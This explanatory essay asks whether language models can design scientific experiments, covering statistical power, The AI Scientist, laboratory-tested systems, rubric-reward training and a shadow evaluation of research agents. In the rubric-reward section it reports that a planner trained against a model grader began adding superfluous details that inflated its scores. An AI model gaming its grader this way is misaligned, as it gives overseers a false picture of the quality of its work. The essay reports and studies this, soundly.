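# Can language models design scientific experiments, and what happens when the plan is wrong?

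## What designing an experiment involves

Designing an experiment means deciding, before collecting data, which observations would show whether a claim is true. In medicine, the *SPIRIT 2025 statement*, a formal guideline for randomised trials, lists 34 items that a trial's protocol must address at minimum. Machine learning has no such settled custom, and *Reproducibility* (2025) notes that AI publication venues do not require researchers to register their experiments in advance.

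Researchers now ask language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to propose experiments that would test a claim, sometimes to run them, and then to explain the results. *AAAR-1.0* (Lou, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested the design step by itself. Its models proposed experiments for a research idea and gave a reason for each, but did not run them. The plan is the list of experiments that a person or a model proposes before anything runs, including the data, comparisons and measures. It is an open question whether models can write good plans and how bad ones affect the later work.

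### The parts of a plan

For example, a team might claim that its new method for answering factual questions with a language model raises accuracy from 70% to 75%. The existing method looks up passages in an encyclopedia and gives them to the model with the question. In the new method, the model also rewrites the question before the lookup and checks its draft answer against the passages.

The claim "the new method is better" is too vague to test. The planner has to specify which questions it is better at, what it is better than, and by how much, so that some possible result would contradict the claim. The plan also needs a baseline, which is the existing method or condition with which the team compares the new one. Without a baseline, a score of 75% means little, since the questions may be easy.

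The two systems should differ only in the thing under test. Any other difference that could produce the gap is a confounder. Here, the new method calls the language model three times per question and the old method calls it once, so the extra computation might account for the whole gain. To rule that out, the team adds a control that runs the old method three times per question and keeps the most frequent answer. The team also needs an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a method to see what that part contributes. Without one, the team could not tell whether the rewriting or the checking produced the gain.

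A poor choice of data or metric can invalidate an experiment. If the test questions were in the model's training text, the model may have memorized the answers. If the scoring program accepts only exact matches, it marks "NYC" wrong when the answer key has "New York City", so a method that writes names in full gains points without answering more questions correctly.

A sound plan for the example fits in six lines:

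- Claim: on short factual questions, the new method answers 75% correctly where the existing method answers 70%.
- Comparison: the same language model and encyclopedia under both methods, with three model calls per question for each.
- Ablations: the new method without the rewriting step, then without the checking step, to estimate what each contributes.
- Data: 1,250 questions for each system, a random draw from a pool that people wrote after the model's training ended.
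- Metric: the share of answers that agree with the answer key, with spelling variants and abbreviations accepted.
- Verdict: a gain with p < 0.05 supports the claim; a 95% confidence interval wholly below five points counts against it; anything else leaves it open.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM design high-quality experiments?*, divide plans along similar lines, into the choice of experiments and the choice of datasets, baselines and metrics. The experiments include the main comparison, the ablations, and supplementary analyses such as how much computing the method needs. The division is useful because a planner can be good at one part and poor at the other. A planner has to reason about the claim to see that the checking step needs an ablation, but has to know which datasets exist to pick a suitable one. Liu and colleagues give the affected part of a plan a zero, whatever its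 other merits, if the planner invents a dataset or baseline, chooses a metric that does not fit the task, or breaks an explicit constraint.

The most important property of a plan is soundness, which means that the plan can test its hypothesis whatever the result. A plan can have all six lines and still be unsound. Suppose the team ran the old method on last year's language model and the new method on this year's. The code would work and the scores would be accurate, but the team would learn almost nothing about rewriting and checking.

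The verdict line belongs in the plan because people (and models) who have already seen the results can nearly always find a reading that suits them. Writing down the plan and the criteria beforehand is called preregistration. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) offers a template for experiments on language models in which the researcher states the expected effect, its direction if relevant, and what counts as the effect. A lighter template by Hofman and colleagues, summarised in *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026), covers predictive modelling; the researcher fixes the question, variables, data, metrics and baselines before touching the test set. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) used stricter rules. It counted a hypothesis as supported if p fell below 0.05 in the stated direction and as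 "not supported" otherwise, and its software blocked a run if anyone had altered the protocol.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that preregistration is more necessary when an experiment costs only a dollar and takes thirty seconds, because a researcher may keep trying configurations until one "works", and readers of the finished paper will never see the others. That seems right, and the problem is worse with a model that can try hundreds of configurations overnight.

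### How many questions are enough

The plan above specifies 1,250 questions per system. This number comes from a calculation, and it is the easiest part of a plan for a reader to check.

A set of test questions is a sample, so two equally accurate systems will usually get slightly different scores on it by luck. A statistical test limits how often researchers mistake such a difference for a real gain. The researcher chooses a significance level, normally 5%, which is the chance of finding a significant difference when none exists. The test produces a p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the systems were equally accurate. The result counts as significant if the p-value is below 0.05.

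Statistical power concerns the opposite mistake, missing a gain that is there. It is the probability that an experiment detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Planners usually aim for 80%. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, trace that figure to the statistician Jacob Cohen, who treated a false alarm as about four times as serious as a miss. They also give the formula for comparing two proportions when each system answers its own separate set of questions (an unpaired test):

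$$n = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2 \, [\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of questions per system, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the true accuracies. The two $z$ values are points on the standard normal curve that correspond to the significance level $\alpha$ and the power $1-\beta$. For 5% and 80% they are 1.960 and 0.842. The steps are:

1. Add the $z$ values and square the sum: $(1.960 + 0.842)^2 \approx 7.85$.
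2. Add up the random variation in the two scores: $0.70 \times 0.30 + 0.75 \times 0.25 = 0.3975$.
3. Square the gap: $0.05^2 = 0.0025$.
4. Combine them: $7.85 \times 0.3975 / 0.0025 \approx 1{,}248$.

A slightly different approximation in *Statistical primer*, a guide for medical researchers, gives 1,251. About 1,250 questions per system will do.

Now suppose the planner writes "100 questions" instead, which sounds reasonable enough. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the general formula for power. With the variation for separate question sets put in, it becomes

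$$\text{power} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{0.05\sqrt{100}}{\sqrt{0.3975}} - 1.96\right) = \Phi(0.79 - 1.96) \approx 0.12$$

where $\Phi$ is the area under the normal curve to the left of a point. So even if the new method really is five points better, this experiment has about a 12% chance of detecting it. A hundred questions per system would suit a much larger claim, a jump from 70% to about 86%.

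The small experiment will therefore most likely find "no significant difference", a result that is easy to misread. Gan (2025), in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*, points out that it can mean either that there is no effect or that the experiment missed one, and that the statistics alone cannot show which. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true gains that fit the data reasonably well. If both systems score exactly 70% on 1,250 questions each, the interval runs from about −3.6 to +3.6 points, which casts doubt on the claimed five-point gain. On 100 questions each, it runs from about −13 to +13, so the new method could be five points better, as claimed, or ten points worse.

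A significant result from the small experiment would also overstate the true five-point gain more than twofold, because with 100 questions per system, a gap has to reach about 12 points to be statistically significant. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) describes this exaggeration as a general consequence of low power. The team cannot fix the experiment by adding questions until p drops below 0.05, because a researcher who keeps collecting data and testing it will eventually get a significant result even if there is no effect.

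An experiment can legitimately use fewer questions if both systems answer the same ones. A paired test can then look only at the questions on which they disagree, which largely cancels out the luck of drawing easy or hard questions. Across 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that the paired test needed a median of 2.15 times fewer questions. A saving of that size would bring the example down to about 580, though 100 shared questions would still give only about 21% power. Ablations need more questions because each measures only part of the gain. If rewriting and checking each contribute half of it, detecting one contribution of 2.5 points takes roughly 4,900 questions per system in an unpaired test. The six-line plan therefore bases its verdict on the main comparison and treats the ablations as estimates.

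Human researchers also use samples that are too small. Card and colleagues examined claims of improvement on GLUE, a once-standard collection of language tasks, and estimated that only 46% came from comparisons with adequate statistical power. Researchers score a model's plan against an expert's reference plan, usually taken from a published paper, so a model's plan can match the reference and still have too small a sample.

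### From question to explanation

Planning is one step in a series, and a language model can work on any of the steps. The table shows the example at each step, with invented but plausible results.

| Link | What the model receives | What it produces | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | A topic and earlier papers | A claim that a result could contradict | Rewriting and checking add five points |
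| Plan | The claim and a description of the method | Experiments, data, baseline, metric, sample size, verdict rule | The six lines above |
| Execution | The plan, code and computing time | Working programs and raw outputs | 1,250 answers from each system |
| Analysis | Raw outputs and the verdict rule | Scores, intervals and p-values | 75.2% against 70.4%, p = 0.007 |
| Explanation | The scores and the plan | An account of what the results show | The method helps, and mostly through checking |

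Studies differ in how much of the experimental process they leave to the model. *EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives systems a research question from a published paper, an outline of the method, and the paper's code with key parts missing. The systems must design an experiment, change the code, run it and draw a conclusion. Because the outline already points to an approach, this is an easier planning task than starting from only a claim.

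A research agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out several research steps by itself. The tools are typically a computer on which it can run programs, and often access to the web. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave a research agent a research question, six days and $3,000 of model use, and asked it for a paper worthy of a leading AI conference.

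Expert grading is slow and expensive, so many studies use a model judge, a language model that scores another model's output against written criteria. Kon and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini to compare each design, program and conclusion with the original paper's, and also ran the programs to see whether they worked. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes a more recent case, in which GPT-6 Astra graded each of 135 papers by research agents four times on a long list of pass-or-fail criteria. A model judge's opinion of a plan is less reliable than a test that runs a program, because the judge may miss the same errors as the planner.

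A motivation is given before the results and explains why an experiment is needed, as in "without an ablation of the checking step, we cannot tell which step produces the gain". An interpretation is given after the results and explains what they show, as in "accuracy fell by four points without the checking step, so checking contributes most of the gain". *Reproducibility* draws a related distinction between prediction and postdiction, which means forming or improving a hypothesis to fit data already seen. Presenting an interpretation as a motivation makes a lucky finding look like a successful test.

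A reader can judge a motivation from the claim and the plan alone, but an interpretation depends on every earlier step. Even a careful, well-written interpretation can be false because, for example, the baseline ran on last year's model. Error propagation occurs when a faulty step makes a later step worse because the later step uses its output. In *AI for Auto-Research*, Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) warn that errors made early in the research process can grow in later steps, especially when a system produces plausible text without keeping track of its evidence.

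### Three views

The most optimistic view is that models can already design experiments, because their plans are good enough to use and ordinary review will catch the bad ones. Another view, which Kirgis and colleagues' results support, is that models run experiments well but plan them badly, so they quickly and competently carry out studies that cannot answer their questions. A third view is that the answer depends on how easily someone can check the result. If a program can score each attempt in minutes, a poor plan does little harm because the model can try again. But a poor plan may go unnoticed until the end of the study when checking the result requires an expert's judgement or a long experiment.

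People who hold these views disagree about four matters of fact: how generated plans compare with those of experts, whether a model or a person recognises a flawed plan before anyone runs it, how much of a plan's error reaches the interpretation, and whether the checks inside a complete research run stop such errors or only add caveats to them.

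## The case that models can already design experiments

Optimists argue mostly from demonstrations. One system started with a broad topic and produced a paper that passed peer review at a workshop. Others have proposed laboratory experiments that led to new drug candidates, and a fairly small model has learned, from published papers alone, to write better plans. Optimists also expect results to improve as the underlying models do. In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) found that their system wrote better papers when it ran on newer models, and they expect future versions to be "substantially more capable".

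### How The AI Scientist gets from an idea to a paper

That system is The AI Scientist, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and academic partners. It does research only in machine learning, where experiments can run entirely on a computer. In the 2024 version, people supplied working code for a standard training run, and the system drew up a list of experiments and ran them in order. The later version writes its own starting code and goes through six steps:

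1. Ideas: OpenAI's o3 writes proposals that resemble abstracts, each with a problem, a new method and the expected outcome. It searches the literature and drops ideas that are too close to existing work.
2. First test: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 writes a concrete experiment with its code, and the system runs it immediately. This stage ends when a basic prototype works.
3. Tuning: the system varies the training settings until the results stabilise and the code works on at least two datasets.
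4. Main experiments: the system pursues the research question until it has used up the computing budget.
5. Ablations: the system runs these on the resulting method, again until the budget runs out.
6. Paper: a model writes the manuscript from the results and plots, adds citations and revises the text. Another model then reviews it.

In steps 2 to 5, the system searches through a branching tree of attempts. Each attempt consists of a short plan, the code, the results and some plots. If the code crashes, or if GPT-4o judges the plots misleading or unlabelled, the system marks the attempt as buggy and may try to repair it later. GPT-4o also ranks the attempts that worked, using their performance, the course of training and the quality of the plots. The system then extends the most promising ones, several at a time. At the end of each stage, a model picks the best attempt, and the next stage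 starts from there. Each attempt can run for at most an hour, and a whole paper takes from several hours to more than fifteen.

The plan therefore keeps changing while the experiments run. Every idea comes with an experimental plan, but Claude Sonnet 4 writes a new small plan for each attempt, building on the earlier ones. Human researchers often work like this too, and a bad first plan wastes only an hour. The drawback is that the best of many variants may be a fluke, a risk that preregistration guards against. The AI Scientist repeats experiments with different random starting points and reports the average, which helps against a lucky run but does not by itself correct for the number of variants tried.

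### The workshop test

The team submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference, with the organisers' consent. The team had given the system the workshop's broad theme, the limits of deep learning, including ideas that had failed to improve it. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI system, but not which ones.

One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, an average of 6.33, which put it above the workshop's average acceptance threshold and in the top 45% of submissions. That paper reported a negative result. The other two did not reach the threshold. The organisers said they would most likely have accepted the successful paper, but the team withdrew it because it had decided beforehand to withdraw all three.

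People kept the most promising outputs at each stage and chose the final three papers to submit based on whether the idea suited the workshop, whether the code implemented the idea correctly and ran without errors, and whether the formatting was right. Nobody edited the ideas, the code or the text. Yamada and colleagues argue that the filtering only saved money, because without it the system would have produced the same papers along with others.

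That is true, and it fairly answers the suspicion that people wrote the paper, but it leaves the success rate in doubt. Yamada and colleagues list incorrect implementations among the system's common failures, and the filter removed exactly those. One success in three is therefore the rate for papers that experts had already checked. Three papers is also a very small sample, so one success is consistent with any true acceptance rate from about 1% to 91%.

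The workshop's standard for acceptance was also fairly low. It accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% for the main conference, and workshop reviewers judge the written paper without rerunning its experiments. The team reviewed the three papers itself and concluded that one was good enough for a workshop and none for the main conference.

The claim about steady improvement relies on a model judge, the Automated Reviewer, which uses OpenAI's o4-mini to write five reviews of each paper and combines them into a decision. On papers from 2025, which it could not have seen in training, its balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on accepted and rejected papers) was 66%, the same as for human reviewers in an earlier experiment at another conference. However, it would have accepted 52% of the papers that the conference rejected, compared with 17% for the human reviewers. A lenient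 judge can still rank papers in roughly the right order, so the upward trend is probably real, but the finding that recent papers come close to the workshop standard is less reliable.

All of these models are now more than a year old, so the results probably understate what such a system could do today.

### Designs that laboratories have tested

Laboratory experiments are in one way a harder test than peer review, because a persuasive manuscript can't change their results. Researchers have published laboratory results for three systems. Those for Google's Co-Scientist and for Robin, from the research organisation FutureHouse, appeared in *Nature* in May 2026. The third system comes from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden and drew press attention that autumn. The three projects differed a good deal in how much of the work they left to the model.

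| System | Who chose the question | Who chose the experiments | What the laboratory found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Scientist | Researchers | The system proposed drugs; researchers decided which to test | Some candidates were active against leukaemia cells |
| Robin | Researchers named a disease; Robin chose the mechanism to target | Robin proposed the type of test and ranked the drugs; researchers decided how many to test and changed one material | Two drugs made retinal cells take up more debris |
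| Chalmers system | Researchers set the scope; a rule-learning program produced the hypotheses | GPT-4o designed the treatments; other programs picked the controls and did the statistics | Three of nine predictions about yeast held |

Google DeepMind (2026) presents Co-Scientist as a partner that helps researchers find the right hypothesis to test. It consists of several agents built on Gemini 2.0, which generate hypotheses, criticise them, compare them in a tournament and rewrite them. For acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, researchers asked it for an existing drug and for concentrations to use in a standard test of how strongly a drug inhibits cell growth, and they named a cell line, MOLM-13. So they had chosen the disease, the kind of answer and most of the experiment before the system began.

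*When AI Starts Suggesting What Scientists Should Test Next* (Thakur, 2026) reports that researchers then tested selected candidates on four leukaemia cell lines, with a non-cancerous line as a control. One compound, KIRA6, was most active against the KG-1a line and less active against MOLM-13. In a separate 2025 study, researchers tested 25 drugs on small laboratory-grown models of human liver tissue. Co-Scientist had recommended three drugs that act on how genes are regulated, and two of them significantly reduced signs of scarring. Both studies show success at suggesting what to test, but they are weaker evidence that models can design the test, because the researchers did most of that.

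Robin did more of the design. In the first report on the system, *Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025), researchers gave it only the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, which is a major cause of blindness. Robin reviewed 151 papers and proposed ten possible disease mechanisms, each with a cell model and a way to test drugs on it. A language model ranked these proposals by comparing them in pairs. The top-ranked proposal was to look for drugs that help cells at the back of the eye clear away debris. Robin then reviewed about 400 more papers, proposed 30 existing drugs and ranked those too.

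The researchers tested the top five. Robin had suggested feeding the cells fluorescent fragments of photoreceptors, but the researchers used fluorescent beads because they already had them. One drug, Y-27632, worked. Robin then proposed RNA sequencing, which measures how active each gene is, to find out what the drug did in the cells. The results showed a threefold rise in the activity of ABCA1, a gene for a protein that moves fats out of cells. Robin also used the first results to propose more drugs, and the researchers tested ten of them. The best was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma.

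This is the best laboratory evidence for the optimistic view, since Robin chose the mechanism, the type of test and the follow-up. But the first success was partly a rediscovery, because Robin's literature search had turned up a paper showing that Y-27632 had this effect in human retinal cells. Robin produced outlines of experiments and could not yet write protocols precise enough for a laboratory to follow. Its data analysis also depended heavily on prompts from experts. Robin's analysis of the ripasudil data showed a 7.5-fold increase in uptake, while a human analysis showed a 1.75-fold increase.

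The 2025 abstract credits Robin with all the "experimental plans" in the main text. The later *Nature* abstract, which Marginal Revolution's *Robin (it's happening)* (2026) quotes, changes this to "experimental directions", which is slightly more cautious and fits what Robin did better. In an update to its original announcement, FutureHouse (2025) adds validation in retinal cells taken from people, as well as a second candidate, KL001, which acts on the cells' daily rhythm.

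The Chalmers system works on baker's yeast. *Från hypotes och experiment till nya upptäckter* (2026), the university's press release, says in its headline that an autonomous AI does the research itself. The scientific paper, *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026), maintains that people need to give no intellectual input beyond setting the system's scope and limits. People did prepare solutions, move some plates and files by hand, and check each plan for safety.

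The language model did a fairly small share of the work, however. A conventional program learned logical rules from about 60,000 recorded facts about yeast and linked those rules to measured amino acid levels, which gave 1,933 hypotheses. One was that yeast with less arginine should resist caffeine better, so adding arginine should make caffeine more harmful. GPT-4o then wrote several plans for testing each selected hypothesis. A second agent chose the best plan, and a third turned it into instructions for the laboratory robots.

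The arginine prediction held. Caffeine alone cut growth by 53.4%, and adding arginine reduced growth more than their separate effects would explain. The control amino acid, alanine, had a weaker effect. Of the nine predictions about resistance, three were correct, three went the opposite way and three showed no clear effect. One of the three successes was a follow-up that the system derived from its earlier data, in which a compound called aminoadipate partly protected yeast from formic acid.

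A sound experiment can produce results that contradict its hypothesis, so six failed predictions do not count against the plans. In one experiment, glutamate protected yeast from formic acid instead of harming it, but the control, alanine, protected yeast far more, so the effect was not specific to glutamate. A program, not GPT-4o, drew that control from the amino acids that had shown no link to the hypothesis, and the cultivation time and statistical analysis were fixed as well. The study shows that a model from 2024 could fill in a good experimental template, which is useful but well short of designing one. GPT-4o also struggled with hypotheses that combined several conditions, and sometimes confused the direction of an effect.

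Newer models can make basic mistakes too. In a collaboration between OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, GPT-5 designed experiments for robots to run. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* reports that the model included so many new reagents that it specified a negative volume of water. Technicians noticed and ran the experiments anyway, so they must have changed the recipe.

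### The dispute over the CRISPR-like finding

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists have adapted for editing genes. If the agents had chosen where to look and what counted as a find, this would be strong evidence that models can plan research on a large scale.

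Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, disputed Anthropic's account. He called the result "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude (Hunt, 2026, *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*). He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic responded that it does not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team cannot read them (The Irish Times, 2026, *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*).

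Both statements could be true, since specialists might well direct a search towards the same place. A complete record of the instructions people gave the agents would do much to settle the question. Either way, the finding is weak evidence about experimental design, because the agents searched existing data. In early October nobody yet knew what the enzyme system does, and finding out will take experiments.

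### Training a model to plan

A more general argument for the optimistic view is that models can learn to plan. The usual training method is reinforcement learning, which scores a model's attempts at a task and makes high-scoring attempts more likely. A program can score code, but scoring research plans by running every proposed experiment would be far too slow, and in medicine it could be dangerous.

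Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, score plans against checklists. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reads a published paper and identifies up to three ideas as new. For each idea, it describes the research goal and writes a rubric of 15 things that any valid plan must include. Claude Sonnet 4 then cuts each rubric to ten items and keeps only the best goal from each paper, along with its rubric.

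One goal, for instance, is to build a system that rewrites the documentation of software tools so that language models can use the tools better. Some rubric items repeat requirements stated in the goal, such as full automation. The planner has to work out others, such as a rule for when to stop rewriting based on how successive versions compare.

The planner was Qwen3-30B, a fairly small open-weight model, and it saw only the goal. A frozen copy of the same model graded the plan with the rubric in front of it. This can work because checking a plan against a list is easier than writing a good plan. For each item, the grader also looked for breaches of seven general guidelines, for example against vagueness, overlooked flaws and needless cost. An item counted as satisfied only if the grader found no breach. The reward was

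$$r = \frac{\text{items satisfied}}{\text{items in the rubric}} - \mathbf{1}[\text{format violation}]$$

where the last term is 1 if the plan exceeds 750 words or lacks the required markers, and 0 otherwise. A plan that satisfies seven of ten items thus earns 0.7, but the same plan at 800 words earns −0.3. Without a limit, the model could raise its score simply by writing more. The planner wrote eight plans for each goal, and the training favoured those that scored better than the rest of the group.

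A model was trained on 6,872 machine learning goals, and 25 experts then compared its plans for 100 new goals with the untrained model's. Three experts judged each pair of plans and had 45 minutes per comparison. They preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time, and its plans scored an average of 7.89 out of 10, compared with 7.31 for the untrained model's. The experts also considered 84% of the rubric items to be necessary for a good plan.

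The trained model won 72.5% of the comparisons on soundness and 77.1% on meeting the goal's requirements, but only 43.7% on clarity and 36.4% on feasibility. Training had made its plans more thorough but also more complicated. In the later stages of training, the grader's scores kept rising, but scores from Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger judge, no longer rose with them. The plans had begun to include superfluous details that may have inflated the grader's scores. Goel and colleagues therefore used a version of the model from before that point.

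Two other results support the claim that the model learned something about planning beyond how plans usually sound. First, when Goel and colleagues trained a smaller model to imitate model-written summaries of the papers' solutions, the share of rubric items it satisfied fell from 12.0% to 3.4%. It copied the summaries' style, down to the first word, but missed explicit requirements. Training the same small model with rubric rewards brought the share to 29.7%. The summaries were often vague, so this was not an ideal test of imitation, but the difference is large. Second, a model trained only on medical goals improved by 15% on machine learning goals. The 15% figure comes from a jury of three models, whose agreement with the human experts was well above chance but weak.

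The 70% figure comes from experts comparing two versions of the same model, so it does not show how either version's plans would compare with an experienced researcher's. Nobody ran the plans, and a plan can address every item on a list and still fail because of something the list's author did not think of. The study does establish that published papers contain enough information to improve a planner without anyone running experiments. Supporters can reasonably expect the method to do more for stronger models, though GPT-5-Thinking already scored higher than the trained model when Goel and colleagues compared them.

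### Selective reporting and human framing

The main objections are that researchers publish their successes, and that people had often done the hardest part by framing the problem. Both have some merit, but they don't apply to every case.

The complaint about selection applies most to the workshop test, because people picked the papers. It applies less to Robin. Ghareeb and colleagues also had it generate hypotheses for ten other diseases, but their laboratory results cover only one disease. Brunnsåker and colleagues published both their failed and successful predictions. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) also gives the number of attempts. Claude designed proteins to bind to 15 targets and succeeded with 14, and between 22% and 35% of its individual designs worked, compared with a typical 10–15%. These results are impressive and hard to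 attribute to selection. But Claude was designing molecules, which is a different task from deciding what experiment would test a claim.

*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) proposes a narrower reading of the Co-Scientist results: in expert-guided settings, the system generated candidates that cell experiments supported. Supporters can answer that supervisors often choose doctoral students' questions too, and nobody concludes that those students cannot design experiments. Goel and colleagues deliberately leave it to researchers to judge what is new and worth studying.

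This answer works if people supply only the question. It is weaker if they also supply parts of the plan. In the leukaemia study, people chose the test, and in the yeast study, they set the control procedure and the analysis. Robin is the strongest example here, although people had designed the sequence it followed, from mechanism to test to drug.

Robin's results also lack a baseline that a good plan would include, which is a comparison with drugs that experts had picked for the same disease without Robin's help. Ghareeb and colleagues compared each drug with an inactive control, which shows whether the drug works in the test. Ripasudil may well be a good find, but the experiment cannot show whether Robin chose better than an experienced biologist would have.

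## The case that models run experiments well but plan them badly

In August 2026 Kirgis and colleagues, a team centred at Princeton University, came closer to the comparison with experts that Robin's results lack. In what they call a shadow evaluation, they gave research agents the questions behind unpublished studies that human researchers had already spent months on, without showing the agents the studies. Those researchers then graded the agents' papers. The agents handled the programming and ran hundreds of experiments, but the researchers firmly rejected both papers, largely because the experiments could not support the conclusions.

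### Why the team avoided blind peer review

The AI Scientist's successful workshop paper passed blind review, in which reviewers do not know who wrote a paper. Kirgis and colleagues consider such review a weak test of research ability, partly because its decisions are so random. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again.

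These two figures are consistent. If each committee accepts 25 of 100 papers and the two disagree on 25, each has accepted about 12 that the other rejected, which is half of its list. A shortage of reviews does not explain the disagreement, since 99.7% of the 2021 submissions had at least three reviews by the time authors first saw them, according to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023).

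Reviewers also check less than outsiders might assume. Conferences match papers to reviewers automatically, and often badly. NeurIPS tells reviewers to examine the core arguments but not to verify every line. A reviewer with only a few hours may well miss an unsuitable dataset in a well-written paper.

Because papers are cheap to generate, a developer can also submit many and announce only the acceptances. The AI Scientist's team did report its two failed submissions.

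The randomness of peer review is a good reason not to conclude much from one accepted paper, but it is a weaker argument against peer review itself. A developer could average out much of the noise by submitting a hundred papers and publishing every decision. Reviewers would still check the papers shallowly, which is a more serious defect when judging experimental plans.

### Two questions with unpublished answers

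Both original studies were NeurIPS 2026 submissions that were not yet public, so the agents could not have learned the findings in training or looked them up.

The first question was whether researchers can break a persona, a stable style of behaviour that a language model shows, into separate traits and control each one by changing the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training). The agent had to produce a method for shifting traits, test whether the traits were independent, and check at least one effect on behaviour that it had not trained directly.

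The second concerned TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables, such as patient records. Its accuracy can fall unnoticed when new data differ from the examples it works from. The agent had to design an alarm that would detect such a fall without knowing the right answers and ignore harmless changes in the data. It also had to explain why the design depended on special features of this type of model.

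The studies' authors wrote the questions, without hinting at promising approaches, and helped set the budgets. The agents all used Claude Opus 4.8 inside OpenClaw, a scaffold (software that gives a model its tools, instructions and memory). Each agent had $3,000 of credit for model use, additional credit for graphics processors, and full web access. It could also start subagents, which are separate runs of the model that take on part of the work.

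The original deadline was five days. The agents' own reviews were still weak rejections by then, so the team gave the agents a sixth day. Otherwise, people stepped in only to fix a software bug and to ask for a more readable rewrite.

David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute gave the persona paper 2 out of 6, a "Reject". Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto gave the TabPFN paper 1 out of 6, a "Strong Reject". Neither paper scored above 2 out of 4 for quality, clarity or significance, though Africa gave the persona paper 3 for originality.

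These grades also reflect things other than planning, such as dense prose and a lack of novelty. Both papers also exceeded the nine-page limit, which would have disqualified them at NeurIPS before review. The written reviews and the agents' logs are better evidence about planning. The team spent more than a hundred hours on the logs, according to its essay on the study, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*.

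### What the agents did well

The agents reviewed the literature, used hundreds of hours of processor time and wrote code to reproduce every result in their papers. When four rented machines kept crashing in the TabPFN run, the agent traced the fault to a missing system directory and fixed it. Later, a replication seemed to reverse its main finding, so the agent checked the statistics and found an error.

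This fits an earlier test by the same group, CRUX, in which an OpenClaw agent using the older Claude Opus 4.6 built and released an iPhone app by itself. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* introduces CRUX as a project for evaluating AI on long, messy tasks.

Before the research runs, twelve of the coauthors made forecasts. They knew how the scaffold worked but had not seen the research questions.

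| Possible outcome | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The authors would at least weakly accept the paper | Median probability of 30% | They rejected both |
| The agent would take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid | 10 of 12 said yes, 2 said it depends | Both agents did |
| The agent would get stuck in a loop of errors it could not resolve | 9 of 11 expected it | The agents resolved every obstacle except one OpenClaw bug |
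| The agent would select or manipulate results to look better | 7 of 11 expected it | The team found no hidden or misrepresented results in the papers |

The forecasters were too pessimistic about engineering and honesty, but right about shortcuts. Their individual estimates of the chance of acceptance ranged from 10% or less to 95%, so even people who study AI for a living had little idea what to expect. The two rejections give little evidence about which estimates were right, because if each paper had a 30% chance of acceptance, both would be rejected about half the time ($0.7^2 = 0.49$).

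Both authors also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early approaches, so "models plan badly" is too broad. The agents were bad at choosing data and tests that could show whether a hypothesis was true, and even worse at changing the plan after a disappointing result.

### Where the plans went wrong

The persona agent's problems began with its data. It picked five traits by hand (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical), and when it expanded the set to ten, its results no longer held. Africa thought it should have chosen the traits on a principled basis, such as an established model of personality. The agent also had few training texts, which it had written itself or generated with a model.

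The main measure was also weak. The agent scored each trait by the share of generated words that appeared on a list for that trait. But it had trained the model on text typical of the trait, so the score could rise just because the model had picked up the vocabulary. The experiment could therefore seem to succeed even if the persona had not changed in any deeper way, which makes it unsound in the sense defined earlier. Model judges provided a second measure, but only for some runs.

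The TabPFN agent tested its alarm on artificial changes it had made to real tables, and used naturally occurring changes only in a final set of experiments. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, the alarm scored 0.76 on artificial changes and 0.60 on natural ones. The agent had also written its own version of a baseline method whose original code was public, so Nguyen could not be sure that the comparison was fair. He added that the alarm closely resembled existing methods.

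Both agents then used small, quick experiments to decide which hypotheses to keep. Such experiments usually miss a real effect, as the power calculation showed, but the agents treated null results as refutations. An agent that does this will discard a true hypothesis four times out of five if the test has 20% power. Because the agents tested their most ambitious hypotheses first, they discarded their best ideas early, and each ended up with the weakest approach on its list.

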